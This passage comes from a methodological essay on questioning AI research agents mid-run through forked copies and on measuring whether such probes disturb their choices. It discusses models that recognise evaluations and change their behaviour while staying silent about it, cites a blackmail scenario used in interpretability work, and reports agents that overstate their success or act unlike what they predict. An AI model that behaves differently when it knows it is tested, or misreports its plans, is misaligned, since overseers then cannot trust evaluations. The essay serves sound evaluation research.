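*AI Awareness* (2025) reports that studies of situational awareness in language models look at whether a model can tell training, testing and ordinary use apart, notices risks around it, and adapts its behaviour accordingly. AI researchers often use the term this way, but some work keeps the older meaning of perceiving a task, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), for example, mentions a benchmark called SA-Bench that tests models on perception, comprehension and projection. A model could do well on SA-Bench without knowing that it was taking a test, or do badly despite knowing.

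Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the agent's counterpart to a pilot's expectation of a freeze. A pilot who expects a freeze can memorise his altitude in case he is asked for it. Forking removes part of this problem for the agent, because the evaluator can decide to copy it after it has already worked for five hours and fifty-nine minutes. The agent has no reason to prepare during that time unless the task looks like a test from the start.

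The question itself can still reveal that the agent is being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of an agent's long runs are tests, and that someone asks it to choose between three research directions in half of the tests but in only 2% of ordinary runs. An agent that gets the question can infer that it is in a test with about 74% probability. Random timing does not prevent this inference. Using a question that the agent also gets in ordinary work, such as a routine request for its plan before each training run, would help more.

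This matters most when the evaluator suspects the agent of avoiding certain findings. Any agent that has read about scientific method knows that a good researcher would test the rival explanation. *AI Awareness* reports that frontier models can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their responses. If the forked agent says it would run that experiment because it recognises an evaluation, the evaluator may clear the original agent even though it continues to avoid the experiment.

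She can't rely on the agent to mention its suspicion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They built a detector for whether a model's internal activity more closely resembled its activity in a test or in a real conversation. Given one prompt of each kind, the detector could tell which was which more than 70% of the time in every model, at the layer where it worked best.

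Another model read each model's responses to a set of test prompts and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The detector's reading was only weakly correlated (below .19) with whether a response contained such signs. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent hasn't recognised one.

The detector is not very good either. It had to separate real chats from test questions about honesty, and the two may differ in style as well as purpose. Choosing the best of many layers also makes the 70% higher than it would be on new prompts. None of the six models was doing a long research task. But stated awareness has already caused practical trouble. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give its assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

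### Facts, projections and choices

The controller and the agent differ most in what the evaluator can check. Endsley's queries have correct answers, or at least answers that a well-informed expert can judge. The question "Which direction is best?", put to a research agent, usually has no such answer when it is asked.

| Kind of question | Example at hour six | What to score it against |
|---|---|---|
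| Fact | What did run 12 score? | The log |
| Projection | What will the score be if we leave out the new data? | The result, once someone runs the experiment |
| Choice | Tune the method, test a rival explanation or stop? | Usually nothing yet |

Factual questions work as they do in SAGAT, and software can mark the answers. But an agent can know the facts and still choose badly. Li and colleagues asked each system factual questions about a frozen situation and had it make a choice about the same situation, 19,663 times. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong choices were made with every measured fact right. The 85% figure is for GPT-6.1, the most accurate system. Knowing the facts still helped, since GPT-6.1 chose correctly about 90% of the time when it had all the facts right and 70% when it had at least one wrong.

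Li and colleagues calculated the best moves in three simulated worlds and found that many of the GPT-6.1 choices marked wrong were just as good as the approved ones. In one world, this was true of 96% of the choices marked wrong when the model had the facts right. If marking is this unreliable in a household game with a known set of moves, it will be even less reliable in research.

The factual questions may also be the wrong ones. Li and colleagues give a test for this. If the correct answers are the same in several situations but no single action is right in all of them, knowing the answers isn't enough to decide what to do. In the example, two agents could have identical scores for all twelve runs, one because its method has reached its limit and the other because the scoring script is broken. The first should perhaps stop, while the second should fix the script. An evaluator who asks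 only about scores can't tell whether either agent understands its position.

Projection questions come closer to testing research judgment, and their answers can still be checked. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) used R² to measure how well models' predictions matched the results. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. At their maximum reasoning settings, Opus 5.5 reached 0.49, Fable 5.1 reached 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38. An R² of 0.49 means the typical error is about 29% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average.

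All three did worse with less reasoning, and Opus 5.5 fell to 0.35 at the lowest setting. An agent that moves quickly from run to run may therefore make worse projections than its fork does when someone asks the fork a direct question and lets it think. The same problem arises with the controller who works out a conflict only during the freeze.

A simple rule can also score well on projection. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models' predictions with two such rules, repeating the last score and repeating the best score so far. Repeating the best score gave an average error of 56% of the typical change between one experiment and the next. If an agent's scores usually change by 4 points between runs, that rule would be off by a little over 2 points on average. An agent that projects "about the same as before" at hour six may therefore fall within a reasonable tolerance band without understanding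 why progress has stalled.

To grade an agent's projection of an experiment's result, someone has to run the experiment. If the original run includes that experiment anyway, the evaluator gets the answer at no extra cost. Otherwise she has to pay for the computing, and she may need several runs because a single training run can score high or low by chance.

### Scoring a choice

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) calls it an open question how to evaluate an arbitrary research decision. The paper scores a model's proposed decision by its similarity to what a human researcher did next. This is practical, but it marks down proposals that are better than the human's decision, and that decision may have been a mistake.

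Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* examined 129 moments when someone working with the company's Claude models had probably taken a detour. Researchers showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the human had done. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%.

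Anthropic acknowledges that picking moments where the human went wrong makes the comparison between models and people unfair. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another, although with 129 moments each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points. The judge had information on how the human's direction had worked out, but nobody had tried the model's, and an untested suggestion can look better than it would prove in practice. The judge may also rate suggestions higher when they sound like its own.

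Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, used cases where agents had tried two different directions. Some came from separate attempts at the same task that diverged, and others from single runs in which an agent abandoned one direction and succeeded with another. They froze the record at the point of decision, hid everything after it and asked a model to choose between the two directions. This is close to a freeze probe, except that the model is usually looking at another agent's work, like the people who watched films of a control room.

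Each model answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and had to be right both times to get credit, so guessing would score 25%. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record and 21.0% when it emerged only after substantial further work. Pan and colleagues take the overall result as a sign that current models have limited "taste" in research and engineering. That seems right for the questions with visible evidence, but a wrong answer to the others may not reflect poor judgment. If nothing at hour six can reveal that the scoring script is broken, an agent that keeps tuning has made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

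The questions taken from single runs have another bias, because each is built so that the direction the acting agent took is the wrong answer. A model with the same inclinations as that agent will tend to choose that answer too, which could help explain why the average fell slightly below chance.

Two human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 170 of the 172 cases where they expressed a preference, but they had first read summaries of what happened next. Their agreement shows that the labels fit the outcomes, though not whether anyone could have known in advance.

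Outcomes are also noisy. Lim and colleagues ran the same unaided agent on the school mathematics task three times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Suppose that testing the rival explanation scores 5 points higher than tuning on average, and that each branch's score has that same standard deviation. Tuning would still score higher in about 36% of single comparisons. Pan and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding unclear cases, which left only about 11% of their original decision points. An evaluator who wants to ask about hour six of one particular run can't select cases this way.

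"Stop" is the hardest option to score. Whether the agent should stop depends on what it might find in the next four hours and on what that computing time is worth to whoever is paying, a value that no log contains.

### Asking what it would do

The evaluator can make her question easier to check by asking what the agent will do next instead of what would be best. The original run is still going, so she can compare the answer with what the agent does. This question doesn't assess whether the choice is a good one, but that may be acceptable if she mainly wants to know what the agent is going to do.

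The agent's answer is then a report about itself, and the evidence on such reports is not encouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves consistently, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, but that their descriptions fit other models about as well as the models that gave them. In the terms used for SAGAT, the reports were reliable but not very valid. Forcing the models to choose between two answers gave no general advantage. However, Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Binder and colleagues (2025) in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could.

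Evaluators should be even more cautious about an agent's explanations of its choices. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open-weight models were asked to report on interventions in their own computation. Their direct reports carried no information about the interventions, although the confidence of one or two models did. If the forked agent says it had been planning to check the scoring script all along, the evaluator should look for signs of the plan in the transcript from before hour six.

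Agents also tend to overestimate their chance of success, which may affect whether they choose to stop. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Although agents had less information before starting, their estimates at that point tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews at the end, but the difference was not always significant. An agent at hour six that gives run 13 a good chance of breaking the deadlock may say the same about run 14.

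Even an accurate prediction may not require self-knowledge. In 1,338 runs on tasks like the one in the example, Lim and colleagues found that only 74 of 3,557 successive pairs of training runs (2.1%) involved a change of strategy. An agent that always answered "my next training run will use the same strategy" would be right about 98% of the time, and an evaluator could match that accuracy by making the same prediction without asking the agent. The informative cases are the rare ones in which the fork says it will change strategy. In those cases, the evaluator has to find out whether the original was about to make the same change, while allowing for the effects of the order and wording of the answer options and for agents that don't do what they say.

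## How can one test whether a probe disturbs an AI agent's judgment?

At hour six, the forked agent says it will check the scoring script, while the original agent launches run 13. The question may have changed the fork's plans, but one comparison can't show this. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two forks from the same step can act differently even if nobody questions either one. In one example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent read a test file early and fixed the bug, while a fork that opened the documentation instead failed. The paper cautions that a single pair like this doesn't establish that the early choice caused the different outcomes.

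The evaluator therefore has to compare many forks that got the question with many that didn't. Endsley's air combat experiment separated the effect of a freeze from the effect of expecting one, and the design proposed below adapts it to research agents.

### Five groups of forks

The evaluator saves the run at hour six, makes several hundred forks for each group (or "arm"), and adds something different to the context in each:

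| Arm | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|
| No probe | Nothing |
| Pause message | A note that the run has resumed after a pause |
| Unrelated question | A multiple-choice question on another subject, which the agent answers |
| Directions probe | A question about whether to tune the method, test a rival explanation or stop, which the agent answers |
| Notice | A statement that questions about the project may come later, though none does |

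The questions and answers stay in the context. Comparing the directions probe with no probe measures the total effect of asking, which the evaluator needs to know before leaving questions in a run. The other arms help explain that effect.

The difference between the pause message and no probe is the effect of receiving any new message. That effect can be large, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, which studied what 13 open-weight models do after a tool call fails. When the researchers replaced the failed call with a note in the user's earlier message, one Llama model kept calling tools even if no further call could help. An explicit order not to call any tool again made no difference in 60 cases. Putting a new user message after the failed call made the model stop in 59 of 60 cases.

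The pause message shouldn't suggest that time is short. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, over 90% of the new errors that followed an instruction to speed up came from models ending their reasoning too early.

Comparing the unrelated question with the pause message measures the effect of having to answer something. Martorell and Bianchi's results give a reason to include the unrelated question. Their detectors' readings at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The reading at the start of an answer about the length of the last reply had a correlation of only 0.15 with the reading at the start of the next ordinary reply, and for questions about the model's own state the correlation was 0.12. If the evaluator tested only the directions probe, she might attribute to its content an effect that any question would have had.

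Comparing the directions probe with the unrelated question isolates the effect of the probe's content, provided the two questions are similar in length and format. That effect still combines two things, because the probe names three options and makes the agent choose among them. An evaluator can separate these by adding an arm that lists the options without asking anything. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar limitation. The researchers removed a tool the agent still needed and, in the same step, stated that another system would do the remaining work, so they could measure only the joint effect on the agent's progress reports.

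The notice is also a message, so the evaluator should compare it with the pause message to find the effect of expecting questions. A notice given at hour six can affect only what the agent does after that. Endsley warned her pilots before they took off, so they had the whole flight to prepare. To test whether an agent prepares, perhaps by keeping more careful notes, the evaluator would have to give the notice at hour one and let the forks run for hours. That takes far more compute, and the forks would be in different situations by hour six.

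The agent should write its own answers to the probe, even though pasting in a standard answer would make the forks more alike. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning to discourage them from blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences had little effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had larger effects. A pasted answer could likewise affect the agent less than its own answer would, making the probe look more harmless than it is.

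All five arms, including the one with no probe, should start from the same restored copy, because restoring a run might change what the agent does. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), for example, the software saves a coding agent's workspace, tools, history, settings and counters, then resumes both the changed run and its unchanged comparison from that state. The counters matter because an agent that uses up one of its remaining steps answering a question may choose differently with fewer steps left.

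### Classifying what the agent does next

The outcome for each fork is its next research action: continuing to tune, testing a rival explanation or handing in a model. An agent may read logs first, so the evaluator lets the fork run until it takes one of these actions. She can then delete the fork before a new training job uses much computing time.

The probe's effect on the next action may not last, though. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, counted an average of 8.5 changes of direction per run on a difficult web search benchmark and 2.1 on a coding benchmark. An agent might respond to the probe by checking the scoring script, then go straight back to tuning. The evaluator should therefore let some forks run longer and record what they are doing several actions later.

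The raters who classify each fork's action shouldn't know which arm it came from, so they should see the agent's commands and code changes but not the added message or anything the agent writes about it. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar precaution to study whether models' conversational manner changes during long coding sessions. Its judge, a language model, scored each answer without knowing what kind of context had come before it. Agreement between judges was only moderate, with a κ of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

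Careless classification makes probes look safer than they are. If raters misclassify 10% of actions in each direction, a real shift from 60% to 72% appears as a shift from 58% to 67.6%. The measured shift is 9.6 points instead of 12, which would pass as harmless if the evaluator had decided to tolerate anything below 10. Two raters should therefore classify some of the same forks, and the evaluator should settle the categories before seeing the results.

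### How many forks does each arm need?

Suppose 60% of the unprobed forks continue tuning, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift to 70%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of forks she needs in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. She would need about 350 forks per arm, or about 570 if 10% of actions were misclassified.

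Macar and colleagues resampled 100 continuations from each sentence in 20 starting transcripts per model. That is enough to find large effects, but a test with 100 continuations per condition would detect a shift from 60% to 70% only about one time in three.

To show that the probe is harmless, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. If she will tolerate a change of up to Δ in either direction, and the probe truly has no effect, the number per arm is approximately

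n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

With p at 60% and Δ at 10 points, this is about 410 forks per arm. The 1.645 comes from running each of the two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and the 1.28 comes from requiring an 80% chance of passing both. Woo and colleagues used a margin of 5 points for their main comparisons, which would require about 1,640 forks per arm here.

These numbers hold only if the true effect is zero. If the probe raised the share of tuning by 5 points, which is harmless by the evaluator's standard, a test with 410 forks per arm would show equivalence only a little over 40% of the time. She would need more forks if she expects the probe to have a small effect.

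Five arms of 410 forks each make 2,050 forks in total. If each fork begins with a history of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model has to process 205 million tokens, although the software can reuse most of the computation for the part the forks share. Running this many forks takes a lot of computation but is feasible.

The forks must also use the agent's normal sampling settings. Woo and colleagues made their models always choose the most likely next token, so every rerun gave the same result. Any difference between two conditions then comes from the message, but this method can't show that the message made a choice more likely, say from 60% to 70%, because every fork in a condition would do the same thing.

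### Why one step is not enough

Two thousand forks from hour six can precisely measure the probe's effect on this agent at that point, but they provide little evidence about its effect at hour three or on another project. At hour three, for example, the agent may have had such a good result that no question would distract it from tuning.

Imagine that the probe's effect varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the evaluator can afford 400 forks per arm in total. The precision of her estimate of the average effect depends on how she divides them:

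| Steps sampled | Forks per arm at each step | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10.6 points |
| 10 | 40 | 4.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.6 points |

Even a million forks from one step would leave the standard error at 10 points, because the evaluator would still have seen only one step. Spreading the forks over 40 steps removes most of this uncertainty.

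The steps should also come from many runs, since neighbouring steps in a run share most of their history. Woo and colleagues tested one larger model at 30 points in real coding sessions. The model took the correct action 57.8% of the time when they kept the failed call in the history and 45.6% when they removed it (p = .027). But the 30 points came from only six sessions, and leaving out one session could raise the p-value to .077.

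An average can also hide a probe's effect when the probe matters only at some steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that sampled 32 fresh responses from a small model at each of 64 steps in simulated household tasks. The model chose the same action every time at 41 of the steps. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a similar test of agents making medical diagnoses, with ten fresh final answers for each of 200 interviews per model. GPT-5.6 Terra's ten answers were all correct or all wrong in 95% of the interviews, compared with 61% for an open-weight Qwen model.

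If research agents are like this, many of the sampled steps will have an obvious next action that a probe is unlikely to change. Suppose a probe has no effect at 64% of steps and shifts the choice by 20 points at the rest. The average shift is then about 7 points, so the probe could pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin despite its large effect wherever the agent was undecided. The evaluator should report the undecided steps separately and use an extra batch of unprobed forks to identify them. If she used the main comparison group, some steps would look undecided only by chance.

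Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did in the experiment by Li, Krishnan and Padman. Ignoring the direction of each change doesn't solve this, because with ten forks per arm at each step, the two groups will differ by about 17 points on average even if the probe does nothing. The evaluator can compare two unprobed groups to measure the gap expected from chance, or use more forks at fewer steps.

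This experiment shows only whether the probe changes what the agent does, not which steps matter most or which direction would have been better at each.

### Checking a discarded probe

The five-arm experiment doesn't test whether the answer to a discarded probe reflects what the agent would have done. Ding and colleagues used discarded probes at 12 points in a coding session of 9,643 agent steps, because questions left in the session could have changed what the researchers wanted to measure. They compared answers after real and meaningless histories, but that comparison doesn't show how much the question itself shaped the answers.

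If the question asks what the agent will do next, the evaluator can compare the answers with what the unprobed forks did. If 85% of the questioned forks say they will keep tuning and only 60% of the unprobed forks do, the answers are misleading, either because the question changed the plan or because the agent predicts its own actions badly. Comparing each answer in the directions probe arm with that fork's next action is a weaker test, because an agent that has just announced a plan may follow it to stay consistent.

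If the question asks which direction is best, the evaluator has no action to compare the answer with directly, but can word the question differently in separate forks and see whether the answers agree. One version could reverse the order of the options. Another could leave them out and ask for a plan for the next run, as a colleague might, which would also look less like a test.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models by giving them summaries of machine learning projects and asking them to choose between two directions for further work. Swapping the order of the options changed the choice in 12.5% to 28.7% of 80 pairs, depending on the model. The researchers then reworded the questions where a model had chosen differently from the project's authors in both orders. The models kept 66.9% to 80.5% of these choices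 on average, depending on the rewording, and most of the rest became dependent on the order. An evaluator who asks a research agent only once could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a preference.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues got more consistent results for confidence ratings. They found the same general pattern whether they asked for a rating within the agent's tool calls, in its ordinary text or in a separate call to the model. They were testing how well confidence predicts success, though, and didn't check whether asking for ratings changed what the agents did.

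If an agent gives the same answer to differently worded probes, that is some evidence that it already held the view, but not proof, because every wording might prompt it to think of the scoring script for the first time. Different answers are more informative, because at least one of them must depend on how the evaluator asked.

### Which SAGAT rules still apply?

Endsley's advice to choose the moments at random still applies, but here the reason is to make the chosen steps representative. Random timing keeps people from learning to expect freezes at important moments, but an agent in one fork can't learn this because it can't see the probes in the others. The evaluator can take more steps from periods that interest her if she gives them less weight in the overall average. If she leaves several probes in one run, the agent can see the earlier ones, and unpredictable timing matters again.

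SAGAT varies its questions so that people can't prepare for a few familiar queries. Varied questions are also useful with forks, because they show whether a result depends on one wording. The evaluator should use several versions of both the directions probe and the unrelated question.

The evaluator should also score each direction separately. Suppose the probe raises the share of forks that test a rival explanation from 20% to 30% and lowers the share that stop from 20% to 10%. The share that keep tuning stays at 60%, so an evaluator who recorded only that share would miss both changes.

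The rule about keeping freezes short doesn't apply to agents. A human may forget the situation during a long pause, but an agent's context doesn't change while the evaluator waits, as long as she also stops the clock and any running jobs. The length of the agent's answer matters more, because a long answer takes up space in the context. The evaluator should also keep the amount of reasoning at its normal setting, because extra reasoning could change the answer. Pan and colleagues found that more reasoning hardly changed how well two models chose between directions, but models predict experimental results better when they reason more.

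Training trials are unnecessary as well, because a fork doesn't learn from the others. Practice questions left in its context would also lead the agent to expect more. The evaluator can test the wording on other runs beforehand to make sure agents answer in a usable form.

Finally, she should report every departure from the plan, including forks that crashed or gave an unreadable answer, and count them separately for each arm. Woo and colleagues show why this matters. On one benchmark, the program with their error messages seemed to beat three rival programs. But each rival had between 120 and 137 runs end in errors, all with the same Llama model, because it couldn't handle the format of the model's tool calls or its message history. When the researchers switched their messages on and off within their own program, they found no measurable benefit from them.
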